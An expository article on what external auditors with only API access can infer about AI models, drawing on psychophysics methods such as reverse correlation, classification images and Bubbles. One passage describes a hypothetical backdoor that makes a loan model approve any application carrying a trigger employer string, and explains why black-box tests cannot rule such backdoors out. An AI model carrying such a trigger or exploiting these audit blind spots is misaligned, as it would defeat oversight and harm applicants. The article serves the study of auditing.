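# How much external auditors can learn about model internals from black-box perturbation alone

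## What can an auditor with only an API observe?

In an AI audit, people examine an AI system in a structured way to find risks and check whether it meets a stated standard. External auditors do not work for the company that built the system, and often the company gives them access only to its API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends the model a request and gets a reply. The model stays on the company's servers, so the auditor cannot see its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a request into a reply, or its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The auditor can only change the request, see how the reply changes, and infer something about the model from the pattern, much as psychologists do when they study human vision. Each change to the request is called a perturbation.

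Few external organisations audit the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes among them the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Academic researchers also often have only API access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a developer's own staff may see everything. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds regulators and incident-response teams that arrive after something has gone wrong. Anyone can download a model with published weights and inspect its internals, so access is a problem for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude.

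### What an API returns

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications and answer each with one word, "approve" or "refuse". An auditor can submit an application and see which word comes back. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response*, a reply can also include citations, records of the tools the model used and an encrypted copy of its reasoning. The reply comes from the whole product, of which the model is one part. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that auditors with black-box access can't study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If an application gets no answer, a filter may have blocked it, and the auditor may have learned nothing about the model.

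Some APIs also return log-probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next, then draws one. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of those probabilities. These APIs typically return the value for the chosen token and for a few of the most likely alternatives. If the loan model returns −0.36 for "approve" and −1.20 for "refuse", the probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.30, and the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of their ratio) are 0.84.

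Without log-probabilities, the auditor has to estimate the chance of approval by sending the same application repeatedly and counting the approvals. The standard error of that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries. For a probability near one half, it is five percentage points after 100 tries and half a point after 10,000. So if a perturbation moves the chance of approval by one point, the auditor can see the change in a single pair of log-probabilities but can't distinguish it from sampling noise with 100 tries.

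Several of the best current models do not return log-probabilities. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities and temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers can switch reasoning off in smaller GPT-6 models but not in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic lets customers reach Claude through an interface built for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the API ignores requests for log-probabilities there and, on recent models, rejects any temperature below 1. In these cases, an auditor can neither see the probabilities nor make the answers less random. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get log-probabilities from Gemini through the company's Vertex AI service, but a user who moved to a newer Google interface reported in a forum post,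 *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the fields were missing.

A model's reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. OpenAI does not show this text to API customers. It gives them a count of the reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary, though it may require them to verify their organisation first. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models omit it unless the customer requests it. Requests to reproduce the reasoning in the reply may be refused. An auditor who perturbs an input and compares the two summaries is therefore observing the combined behaviour of two models.

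Every query is subject to quotas and terms of use. Brundage and colleagues complain of "crushingly low rate limits". They also describe providers that update a model during an evaluation or, when overloaded, switch to a weaker or quantized version (one with its weights rounded to save memory) without telling anyone. An auditor who gets two different replies may therefore have queried two different models.

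Providers' efforts to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also interfere with audits. OpenAI cites distillation as a reason why its API strips stored reasoning from a conversation in certain cases. From GPT-6.2 onward, one of those cases is when something before the reasoning has been edited. An auditor who wants to know how an early message affects a later answer would make that kind of edit. If the answer changes, the auditor has to work out whether the edit or the missing reasoning caused it.

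### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues describe AI auditors' access using terms adapted from security and software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and architecture. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents, logs and staff. An auditor with any of the other three kinds of access may or may not have this one.

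An API that returns log-probabilities gives an auditor slightly more than black-box access. A reasoning summary is harder to classify because it arrives as ordinary text but describes reasoning that the provider withholds. Casper and colleagues describe "many corresponding shades of grey" between black-box and white-box access. The closest to white-box is what they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

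The field also hasn't agreed on where to draw the lines between categories of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts some of the same items differently from a paper Brundage's group published in the same month.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
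|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | not listed | black-box | grey-box |
| A version without safety training | not listed | black-box | outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the model) | white-box | grey-box on the auditor's own data, white-box with the auditor's own training objective | outside-the-box |
| Training data | outside-the-box | a separate category, "model information" | outside-the-box |

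*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* departs further, because its grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and has its own logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but no view of the model's internals. Two audits can both be called "grey-box" and rest on quite different evidence, so a reader needs a list of what the auditor had access to.

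### Changing the input and changing the inside

For an auditor with only an API, a perturbation is a controlled or random change to an input. The auditor of the loan model might raise the stated income by £1,000, swap one postcode for another, reword a sentence or add typing errors to the form. An auditor of an image model might add random noise to the pixels.

Researchers who hold the weights can stop the computation partway, add noise to the activations or overwrite some of them, and let the model finish from there. They can also change the weights and rerun the model. Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to view and change a model's internal states as white-box access. An ordinary API request doesn't provide this ability.

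Let x be a model's input, h(x) its activations at some layer, and g the rest of the computation, so that the output is g(h(x)). An auditor with an API can replace x with another input x′ and observe g(h(x′)), while a researcher with access to the model's internals can add a disturbance ε at that layer and observe g(h(x) + ε). If no input produces the state h(x) + ε, the auditor cannot observe what the model does in it. Even if some input does, the auditor has no direct way of knowing which.

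An API may also let users raise the temperature or fine-tune the model, both of which can look like internal perturbation. Raising the temperature makes the output more random, but only at the last step, after the model has computed its probabilities. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but the customer chooses the training examples and never sees or chooses the weight changes themselves. Fine-tuning goes beyond black-box access in all three of the schemes above.

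### Five kinds of claim

Auditors often draw five kinds of claim from these observations, ranging from modest to very ambitious. The claims are presented roughly in order of increasing difficulty, and the loan model can illustrate each one. In this simplified example, the model always gives the same answer to the same application, and the form contains an income, a debt, a postcode and an employer's name.

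The most modest claim an auditor can make is about how the model behaved on the inputs tried. For example, an auditor might send 500 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and report that in 40 pairs the model approved one application and refused the other. This claim covers only those 1,000 applications, on the dates and settings of the test, and whichever version of the model was answering at the time.

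A functional description does. It is a statement of which outputs follow from which inputs over a whole range, including inputs that nobody has sent. For the loan model it might be a formula. Write I for income and D for debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and let P be 1 for postcodes on a certain list and 0 for all others. The auditor then claims that, for every income up to £200,000 and every debt up to £100,000, the model approves exactly when

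2I − 3D − P ≥ 5.

An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 8 − 3 = 5 and gets the loan. The same applicant at a listed postcode scores 4 and would need another £5,000 of income to get the loan. A formula like this, fitted by an auditor to the model's answers, is a simple surrogate, which is a stand-in that reproduces the audited model's outputs.

Structural facts describe the model itself, such as its width (the number of values it carries from each layer to the next) or its identity. The lender may have bought the system from a vendor who advertises a purpose-built model, and the auditor may suspect that it is a relabelled copy of a free one, or a cheaper version than the contract promised. A structural fact can be as short as a number or a name, but it is still a fact about the model's internals, and the formula above does not contain it.

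The mechanism is the set of intermediate quantities and steps by which the model gets from the application to the answer. A functional description doesn't include them. For example, the model might base the one-point penalty for listed postcodes on the rate at which past borrowers in each area failed to repay, or it might use the postcode to guess the applicant's ethnicity and mark down the groups it associates with default. If both routes penalise the same postcodes by the same amount, the same formula describes both, but a court or a rejected applicant would care a great deal which one the model uses. Casper and colleagues raise this worry about fairness audits, where a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

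The last claim is that a hidden behaviour is absent. Suppose someone involved in training has taught the loan model to approve any application in which the employer's name is one particular string of characters, regardless of income and debt. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The employer field alone allows about 10³¹ strings of 20 characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits. Finding no backdoor in the tested applications therefore does not establish that the model has none, which is a claim about every string the field accepts.

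## How do psychophysicists infer a hidden template from responses to noise?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates people's judgements to physical stimuli such as lights and sounds. A psychophysicist, like an auditor with an API, has only the stimulus and the answer to work from. Since the 1970s, psychophysicists have used a technique called reverse correlation. They add random noise to a stimulus, ask for a judgement, and repeat this thousands of times. They then work out which parts of the noise tended to go with which answers.

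Ahumada and Lovell introduced the technique in a 1971 study of hearing. Listeners reported whether they heard a tone in a burst of noise, as Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023) recount in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*. Because the noise was random, it had extra energy at a particular pitch on some trials. If listeners answered "yes" more often on those trials, energy at that pitch must have counted towards a "yes". In 1996 Ahumada applied the idea to vision, in a task where people judged the alignment of two line segments under visual noise. Such an experiment produces a map of how strongly each pixel influenced the answers, which psychophysicists call a classification image.

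### The linear template model

Suppose that on each trial an observer sees one of two images, A or B, under a fresh layer of noise, and has to name the image. The standard model of what happens next has three steps. The observer multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Some internal noise, which differs from trial to trial even when the stimulus doesn't, disturbs the total. The observer then answers "A" if the total is above a fixed criterion and "B" if it isn't. In symbols, the observer computes

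s = w · (S + N) + Z

and answers "A" when s > c. Here S is the image shown (A or B), N is the noise the experimenter added, Z is the internal noise and c is the criterion. The list of weights, w, is the template, and the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up.

The template can differ from both images. If A is a faint spot of light and B is a blank screen, an observer making the best use of the stimulus would put positive weights on the spot and zero everywhere else. A real observer might also be more likely to report a spot when the area around it is dark, which would give the template a ring of negative weights. Or the observer might be unsure where the spot will be and put some weight on pixels far from it. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because several templates can produce the same score.

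### Why averaging the noise recovers the template

The imaginary loan model from the previous section fits this description. Its rule for postcodes without a penalty, 2I − 3D ≥ 5, gives it a template of (2, −3) and a criterion of 5, and it has no internal noise. Under this rule, an applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 is exactly on the threshold. An auditor who doesn't know the formula starts with this applicant's figures, adds a random amount to each, drawn separately from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £2,000, and submits thousands of these altered applications.

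The auditor then averages the random amounts separately for approvals and refusals. Among the approvals, the average change is about +£885 to income and −£1,328 to debt. Among the refusals, the averages are the same size with opposite signs. The income and debt averages are in the ratio 2 to −3, so the auditor has found the template from the answers alone, apart from its overall scale. The auditor can't find the scale this way because multiplying both weights and the criterion by ten would give a model that makes exactly the same decisions.

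The same thing happens with thousands of pixels. If the noise is normally distributed, equally strong at every pixel and independent between pixels, it splits into a part that lines up with the template and a remainder that doesn't. Because the remainder has no effect on the answer, it averages out to zero in both piles. The part that lines up with the template raises or lowers the total, so it is positive on average when the observer answers "A" and negative when the answer is "B". The average noise in each pile is therefore a scaled copy of the template, plus sampling error that shrinks with more trials.

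With two images there are four piles, one for each combination of stimulus and response. The standard estimate of the template is

C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB)

where N_SR is the average noise on trials with stimulus S and response R. N_BA, for example, is the average noise on trials where the observer saw B and answered "A". Errors like these are especially informative one by one, because the noise had to overcome the image. For an observer who is right 75% of the time and has no bias towards either answer, the template shows up three times as strongly in the average noise behind errors as in the average noise behind correct answers. However, errors are also only a third as common, so their average contains more sampling error.

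### How many trials does it take?

Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002), in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, derived how clearly the template stands out from the sampling error. For an unbiased observer who fits the linear model, the signal-to-noise ratio of the classification image is

n · g(d′/2)² / [G(d′/2) · G(−d′/2)] · σ_N² / (σ_N² + σ_Z²)

The "signal" is the squared strength of the template in the image, summed over all the pixels, and the "noise" is the variance of the sampling error at a single pixel. The number of trials is n. The quantity d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell A from B, is the difference between the average totals for the two images divided by the standard deviation of the total. The function g is the height of the standard normal curve, and G is the area under the curve to the left of a given point, so G(d′/2) is the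 observer's proportion of correct answers and G(−d′/2) the proportion of errors. The standard deviation of the added noise at each pixel is σ_N, and that of the internal noise is σ_Z, measured on a scale where the squared weights of the template sum to one.

For example, an observer might complete 10,000 trials, answer 75% correctly, and have internal noise as strong as the external noise. At 75% correct, d′/2 is about 0.67 and g(d′/2) is about 0.318. The middle factor is then 0.318² / (0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.54, and the last factor is one half. The product is 10,000 × 0.54 × 0.5, or about 2,700.

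This total is divided among all the pixels in the image. A 65 by 65 image has 4,225 pixels, so each pixel's share is about 0.64, and at a typical pixel the sampling error is larger than the template. If the experimenter varies only 12 elements of the stimulus, such as the brightness of 12 bars, each element's share is about 224. The table below gives the same calculation for other cases, along with the expected correlation between the estimated template and the true one.

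| Elements that vary | Signal-to-noise ratio per element after 10,000 trials | Expected correlation with the true template | Trials needed for a ratio of 10 per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 224 | over 0.99 | 450 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.98 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 37,000 |
| 4,225 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 157,000 |

The observer is the same in every row, and the number of trials needed grows in direct proportion to the number of dimensions. This holds for people and for any software that fits the model. Cutting dimensions is therefore the most powerful way to reduce the number of trials, but the experimenter has to guess in advance which elements matter. If the observer relies on a fine detail inside one of the 12 bars, an experiment that only makes whole bars brighter or darker will never reveal it.

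The difficulty of the task matters too. The middle factor falls from 0.54 at 75% correct to 0.34 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%. An observer who is almost always right gives nearly the same answers regardless of the noise, and 10,000 trials with such an observer would yield a total of only about 360. Experimenters therefore make the image faint enough that the observer often answers incorrectly. They can also strengthen the external noise so that it outweighs the internal noise. If they adjust the image to keep accuracy at 75%, this at most doubles the total for the observer in this example.

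### Measuring internal noise by repeating trials

To use the formula, an experimenter needs a value for the internal noise, which nobody can observe directly. Experimenters usually estimate it by showing each stimulus twice, with exactly the same noise pattern, and counting how often the two answers agree. An observer without internal noise would always give the same answer both times, and the answers differ more often as internal noise increases.

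For an unbiased observer who is right 75% of the time, agreement ranges from 100%, with no internal noise, to 62.5%, when internal noise far exceeds the external noise. The lower limit is above 50% because the image still biases both answers in the same direction. If internal and external noise are equally strong, the two answers agree about 74% of the time. The experimenter can therefore calculate the ratio of internal to external noise from the observed agreement.

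Showing each stimulus twice makes the template estimate less precise, because the second showing adds no new noise pattern. For the observer in the worked example, using the 10,000 trials to show 5,000 stimuli twice lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about a quarter. But the experimenter learns how much of the observer's behaviour any template could explain. If people often contradict themselves on identical stimuli, even a perfect estimate of the template will often fail to predict their answers.

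### Seeing a letter in pure noise

The middle factor in the formula is largest, about 0.64, when d′ is zero and the image gives the observer no help. Gosselin and Schyns left the image out entirely in an experiment reported in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). They asked people to look for the letter S in white noise, meaning random pixels. No stimulus contained a letter, yet the participants firmly believed they sometimes saw one. Each participant completed 20,000 trials, according to Roop and colleagues, and reverse correlation produced a recognisable S for every one. In a second experiment, Gosselin and Schyns used the same approach to recover a smile that people believed they saw on a face.

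The stimuli had no S in them, so the shape must have come from the participants. Answers to meaningless inputs can therefore reveal something about the system that gives them. Gosselin and Schyns went further and described the recovered shapes as representations in memory, which is harder to establish. The experiment estimates the weights that people applied when told to find an S in noise, and they may use different weights when they read a page of print. Gosselin and Schyns also smoothed the images to remove fine-grained noise. As Roop and colleagues point out, smoothing presupposes that the representation has no fine detail of its own.

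Collecting the data for these experiments can take weeks per participant, and many studies have fewer than five participants, so it is hard to know whether other people would show the same templates. A common shortcut is to add noise to an example, such as a photograph of a face. People then report seeing the target more often and the experiment needs fewer trials, but the results tend to resemble the example. An experimenter who starts from an average face can learn how a participant's idea of a trustworthy face differs from it, but will have trouble discovering an idea that looks nothing like it.

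### Getting more out of each trial

Researchers have also looked for better ways to analyse the answers. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviewed fifteen years of this work, including statistical tests, experiments with more than two possible answers, and methods that treat the estimate as a regression problem. Knoblauch and Maloney proposed the regression approach in 2008. They modelled the chance of each answer directly:

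probability of answering "A" = F(w · N + b_S + k)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b_S is a term that depends on which image was on the screen, and k allows for a bias towards one answer. A computer searches for the values of w, b_S and k that make the recorded answers most probable. This model is called linear-nonlinear because it passes a single weighted sum through a fixed curve. The curve represents the observer's internal noise. The more internal noise there is, the more gradually the chance of an "A" rises as the noise in the image comes to resemble the template.

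Regression has two advantages over averaging, as *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (2013) explains for the study of speech. It does not require normally distributed noise, so experimenters can choose noise that suits the stimulus. It also lets them build in assumptions about the template. If neighbouring pixels probably have similar weights, the analysis can penalise large differences between them, so that each trial helps to estimate many weights at once. This effectively reduces the number of dimensions without changing the stimuli.

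Even without such assumptions, full regression can correct for a flaw in simple averaging. Put the noise patterns in the rows of a table Φ and the answers, coded as +1 and −1, in a column y. The regression estimate is

ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy

Averaging amounts to omitting the factor (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and rescaling, which is fine when the pixels are uncorrelated. But in any finite set of random patterns, some pixels will be correlated by chance, and averaging then attributes part of one pixel's influence to another. In *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022) adjust the noise patterns before the experiment to remove these correlations.

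Roop and colleagues made a stronger assumption, sparsity, which means that a few basic patterns are enough to describe the template. They used cosine waves as the basic patterns, much as common image-compression software does. In their method, an application of compressive sensing, they expressed each noise image as a mixture of these waves and, for each wave, subtracted the total for "no" answers from the total for "yes" answers. They then kept only the strongest waves and converted the result back into an image.

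The researchers tested the method on a simulated observer whose template, at 50 by 50 pixels, was based on one participant in the S experiment. The method worked best when it kept 64 of the 2,500 possible waves. With 1,000 trials, it recovered the template about as accurately as simple averaging did with 10,000. Because the researchers had chosen the template themselves, they could check the estimate against it, which nobody can do with a person. But the gain depends on the template. When they replaced the letter with a single dot, an existing form of sparse regression did better.

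Roop and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which five people had each looked for a face in about 10,500 images of pure noise. Since no one knows a person's true template, they estimated it from part of the data and used it to predict the remaining answers. The sparse method predicted better than averaging for every participant. The largest improvement was from 56% to 61%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

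These low scores are hard to interpret without a measure of internal noise. Suppose an unbiased observer views images of pure noise and has internal noise as strong as the external noise. They would give the same answer to a repeated image only two times in three, and even the exact template would predict just 75% of their answers. A score of 61% would then be almost halfway from guessing to the best possible result. If the observer were perfectly consistent, the same score would mean that the estimated template missed most of what determined their answers. Roop and colleagues didn't estimate the participants' internal noise, so their comparison shows that one method beats another but not how close either comes to the true template.

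### Revealing random parts of an image

In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns had introduced Bubbles, a different way to reduce the number of trials. The experimenter covers an image, rather than adding noise to it, and opens a few small round windows in random places. The participant might see part of an eye and a patch of cheek, and has to decide whether the face is smiling. The windows have soft edges so their outlines don't create distracting shapes. The experimenter opens more windows when the participant does badly and fewer when they do well, to keep accuracy at around 75%.

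Afterwards, the experimenter calculates for each location how often the participant was right when that location was visible. Suppose the left corner of the mouth was visible on 2,000 trials and the participant was right on 1,700 of them, or 85%, while for most of the forehead the figure stayed close to 75%. The participant evidently used the mouth and made little use of the forehead. Because each window covers many pixels, there are far fewer places to test than pixels, and the experiment needs correspondingly fewer trials. The size of the windows also limits the detail, because the experiment can't distinguish two features that always appear in the same window.

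Bubbles shows where the useful information is, while a classification image, which is made using added noise, also shows in which direction each pixel pushes the answer. In the example above, Bubbles would show that the corner of the mouth helps people recognise a smile, but the experimenter would need added noise to learn whether darkening that corner makes people more likely to report one. Bubbles can also reveal only what is already in the picture. If a participant would take a dimple as a sign of a smile but none of the faces has one, Bubbles will not detect this, whereas random noise will occasionally produce something like a dimple.

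## When does a recovered template misdescribe the observer?

Reverse correlation turns any set of answers into a map, even when the observer doesn't work the way the linear model assumes. In the worst case, the map is blank although the noise determined every answer.

Suppose a person watches pure noise and reports whether it contains a thin vertical line. The line may be lighter or darker than the background, and the person's template is a light line. A strongly positive match suggests a light line and a strongly negative match suggests a dark one, so the person answers "yes" in both cases. If they answer "yes" whenever the match is more than one standard deviation above or below zero, they do so on about 32% of trials.

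Every noise pattern has an opposite, with light and dark exchanged. The two patterns are equally likely and get the same answer from this observer, so they cancel when the experimenter averages the noise. The average is zero at every pixel on both "yes" and "no" trials, apart from sampling error, which shrinks as trials are added. An experimenter who trusted this average would conclude that the noise had no influence on the observer.

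### Looking at variances

The answers do leave a trace in how much the match varies. Over all trials its variance is 1, but it is about 2.53 on "yes" trials, which include only large matches, and 0.29 on "no" trials. The experimenter can't compute the match without knowing the template, but can look for the same difference in the pixels. This is called second-order analysis. For every pair of pixels, the experimenter calculates the covariance of their noise (how far they get lighter and darker together) on "yes" trials and subtracts the covariance on "no" trials. If the noise has a variance of 1 at each pixel and the squared weights of the template sum to one, the result for pixels i and j is

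D_ij = (2.53 − 0.29) · w_i · w_j ≈ 2.2 · w_i · w_j

The table of these values shows the template but not whether the line is light or dark, which makes no difference to this observer. An unbiased observer who said "yes" only to positive matches would have equal variances on both kinds of trial, so the table would be all zeros. Structure in the table therefore suggests that the simple linear model is wrong.

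This requires a much longer experiment, because there are far more pairs of pixels than pixels, and each entry contains the product of two small weights, so its signal is faint. The table below gives the number of trials needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 per entry, and repeats the figures for the linear observer from the previous section.

| Elements that vary | Different entries in the second-order table | Trials for the two-sided observer | Trials for the linear observer's template |
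|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 1,300 | 450 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 92,000 | 3,700 |
| 4,225 | 8.9 million | 165 million | 157,000 |

An experimenter who assumes that a single template underlies the whole table can pool the entries and use far fewer trials, but that assumption may be what is in doubt. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, judged the full table for 65-by-65-pixel images too large to estimate reliably and examined only the variance of each pixel.

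### Checking a template against performance

Psychophysicists have several other ways to find out whether the linear model fits. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, showed that the classification image of a linear observer is enough to predict how well that observer performs. Efficiency is the signal energy that an ideal observer would need for a given accuracy, divided by the energy that the person needs. For a linear observer it equals

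r² · σ_N² / (σ_N² + σ_Z²)

where r is the correlation between the observer's template and the ideal one, and σ_N and σ_Z again stand for the external and internal noise. If r is 0.6 and the two kinds of noise are equally strong, efficiency should be 0.36 × 0.5, or 18%. A person who reaches 30% must be using something that the map leaves out.

Experimenters can also compute the template twice, once from trials with the target and once from trials without it. For a linear observer, the two should match. Neri tested whether a map contained any structure by computing it separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials and correlating the results. Two maps of pure sampling error have an expected correlation of zero.

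A stricter test is to predict individual answers to noise that was not used to estimate the template, as Roop and colleagues did with faces. The best possible score depends on both how inconsistent the observer is and why. Suppose a person gives the same answer to 74% of repeated stimuli. If the inconsistency comes from a subset of trials on which they guess, the best possible model will predict 74% of their answers. If it is spread evenly over all trials, the best model will predict about 85%. Experimenters rarely know which case is closer to the truth, so a model that scores 78% might be as good as possible or might be missing something.

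### A nonlinear observer that looked linear

Neri's experiment shows that people can satisfy these checks almost completely and still not be linear. The study had 15 participants and 269,700 trials. In the main task, two displays appeared one after the other for 80 milliseconds each, and the person chose the one containing a faint patch of vertical stripes. To encourage template matching, Neri always placed the patch at the centre of gaze, with clear copies above and below it, and told people after every trial whether they had been right.

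Neri used four kinds of noise, mixed at random from trial to trial. Pixel noise changed each of the 4,225 pixels separately, and line noise changed whole vertical columns. Orientation noise consisted of 12 striped patches at different angles, each with a random contrast. The fourth kind also used 12 patches, but these differed in stripe width. The target stayed the same, so each kind of noise tested a different aspect of how people detected it.

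Each of the four sets of results, taken alone, fitted a linear-nonlinear model. Trials with and without the target gave the same template, and Neri found no second-order structure. The templates predicted individual answers with an accuracy about midway between the two limits described above. When Neri pooled the conditions, measured efficiency was slightly higher than predicted, as earlier studies had also found.

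However, no single linear-nonlinear model could explain all four. In pixel noise, the template was a patch of vertical stripes with no measurable horizontal structure. In orientation noise, horizontal stripes counted against the target about as strongly as vertical stripes counted for it. One template can't produce both results, because if it gives horizontal stripes no weight, adding them leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the output of any curve applied to that sum is unchanged too.

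Neri then tried a model that squares the match with the vertical patch and subtracts the squared match with a horizontal one. It explained the results for orientation noise but failed for pixel noise, because it treats the two orientations symmetrically and people didn't. What worked was a small gain-control circuit, which divides the response to one pattern by the combined strength of several:

response = v / √(v² + h²)

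Here v is the match with the vertical target and h is the match with the same patch turned on its side. If v is 3, the response is 1 when h is 0, and 0.6 when h is 4 or −4. Pixel noise makes h positive as often as negative, so the effect of h averages out, as it did for the two-sided observer. In orientation noise, the horizontal patch almost always had a positive contrast, so making it stronger lowered the response. The same circuit therefore produces a template with horizontal stripes in orientation noise but not in pixel noise.

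The circuit had no adjustable parameters, and it explained on average 94% of the variance in the group's templates for line, orientation and stripe-width noise. It explained only 27% for pixel noise, which Neri attributes to the much larger measurement error. For pixel noise, the evidence for the model is that the maps look similar.

An experimenter who used any single kind of noise would have reported a linear observer and had little reason to doubt it. Even that limited agreement with the linear model broke down in another version of the task, where people had to tell vertical from horizontal patches and Neri placed copies of both around the target. The templates from trials with and without the target differed, and the gain-control model couldn't explain the difference.

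### Uncertainty about position

People often don't know, or can't keep track of, exactly where a target will appear. They may instead compare the template with the image at many locations and answer "yes" if any match is good enough. The average noise then mixes copies of the template from all those locations. If the template is a small spot, the map shows a wide blur, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the observer was looking for something large. If it is a set of stripes, the light stripes of one copy fall on the dark stripes of another, and the map may show nothing.

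Tjan and Nandy proposed a remedy in 2006 that they called signal clamping. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains that they analysed the noise laid over the target on trials that the observer got wrong. Suppose the experimenter shows the letter O or the letter X, always in the same place and clearly enough that the observer is usually right. When the observer mistakes an O for an X, the noise has probably weakened the O at its location. The average noise on these trials therefore contains a sharp negative image of the O. It also contains traces of whatever looked like an X, but these could have been anywhere, so averaging reduces them to a faint haze or removes them.

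The remedy requires keeping errors separate from correct answers and the two letters separate from each other. The standard classification image adds all of these together, which mixes the sharp image with the haze.

### One template or several

An observer may also have several templates for the same answer. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin studied this in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, using four squares, two above the centre of the screen and two below. On each trial, all four squares contained noise and one was lighter than the rest. The person reported whether the lighter square was in the top or the bottom pair. The person might use one template per answer, such as "both top squares light", or a separate template for each of the four positions.

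The standard map can't distinguish these strategies, because it shows two light squares on top and two dark ones below for both. Gold and colleagues therefore sorted the noise by both the answer and the position of the light square, which gave eight averages instead of two. With one template per answer, noise in the left and right squares affects the answer equally, wherever the light square was. With separate templates, the ideal observer converts each match into a likelihood, which grows exponentially with the match, and adds the likelihoods for each pair. If the light square is at the top left, the top-left likelihood usually makes up most of the sum, so noise there affects the answer more than noise at the top right.

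In simulations, the ratio between the two effects was 1 for the model with a single template and about 2.5 for the model with separate templates. Four people, who completed 4,000 trials each, had a combined ratio of about 2.5. The two models predicted the same answer on most trials, but people gave the answer predicted by the separate-template model on 113 of the 135 trials where the models strongly disagreed.

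The results of a second task were less clear. Three people sorted striped patterns by the width of their stripes while the direction of the stripes also varied. The maps again depended on which pattern was on the screen, which rules out a single template per answer. But the model with separate templates was only slightly better at predicting individual answers, and it used a wider range of stripe widths and directions than people did. Gold and colleagues could reject the simplest model but did not know which of the many alternatives was right.

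### When the noise changes the strategy

Reverse correlation also assumes that people do a task the same way with noise as without it. To test whether the kind of noise matters, Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, compared white noise with two kinds of low-pass noise, which looks cloudy because nearby pixels have similar brightness. Their observers judged which way a striped patch was tilted, or distinguished a cube from a pyramid with its top cut off. Each observer completed 10,000 trials per kind of noise, and Conrey and Gold corrected the maps for the correlations between pixels.

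The maps differed markedly. With the solid objects, for example, the maps from low-pass noise contained curved vertical edges that seemed to follow the objects' outlines. People were also more efficient in one of the low-pass noises than in white noise, at about 13% versus 5.5% for the striped patches and 8.4% versus 4.1% for a six-object version of the object task. The obvious explanation is that people adapted their templates to the noise.

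But the templates failed the efficiency check. People did slightly better than their maps predicted in white noise and much better in low-pass noise, where the prediction for the striped patches was too low by several orders of magnitude. The average noise behind errors also showed signs of uncertainty, with a strong negative image of the pattern shown and little or no image of the one reported. Conrey and Gold concluded that people probably did change strategy, but that nonlinear processing made the differences between the maps very hard to interpret. Neri's later results support that caution, since a single gain-control circuit can produce different maps in different noise without changing. Either way, a map made in one kind of noise may be a poor guide to how the same person behaves in another. Conrey and Gold advised experimenters who want to assume a linear observer not to use low-pass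 noise.

### The dispute over Bubbles

Bubbles, the method of Gosselin and Schyns that reveals random parts of an image through small windows, changes the stimulus more drastically than added noise. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, made a mathematical objection to it and a practical one. They proved that for an unbiased linear observer, the expected result of a Bubbles experiment is

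u + v · blur(blur(T × (A − B)))

where T is the template, A and B are the two images, u and v are constants, and each blur has the shape of one window. The result contains the template only where the two images differ. If the observer gives weight to a place where A and B are identical, Bubbles doesn't reveal it, whereas a classification image does. Murray and Gold argued that for a linear observer the experimenter could calculate the Bubbles result from a classification image and had no need for the separate experiment.

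The practical objection was that people may change strategy when they see only fragments. Gosselin and Schyns had shown that people recognised faces about as well from the parts that Bubbles picked out as from whole faces. Murray and Gold replied that a face contains several features that are each enough to recognise it by. A person who normally looks only at the eyes might use the mouth when a window happens to show it, and the map would then include both.

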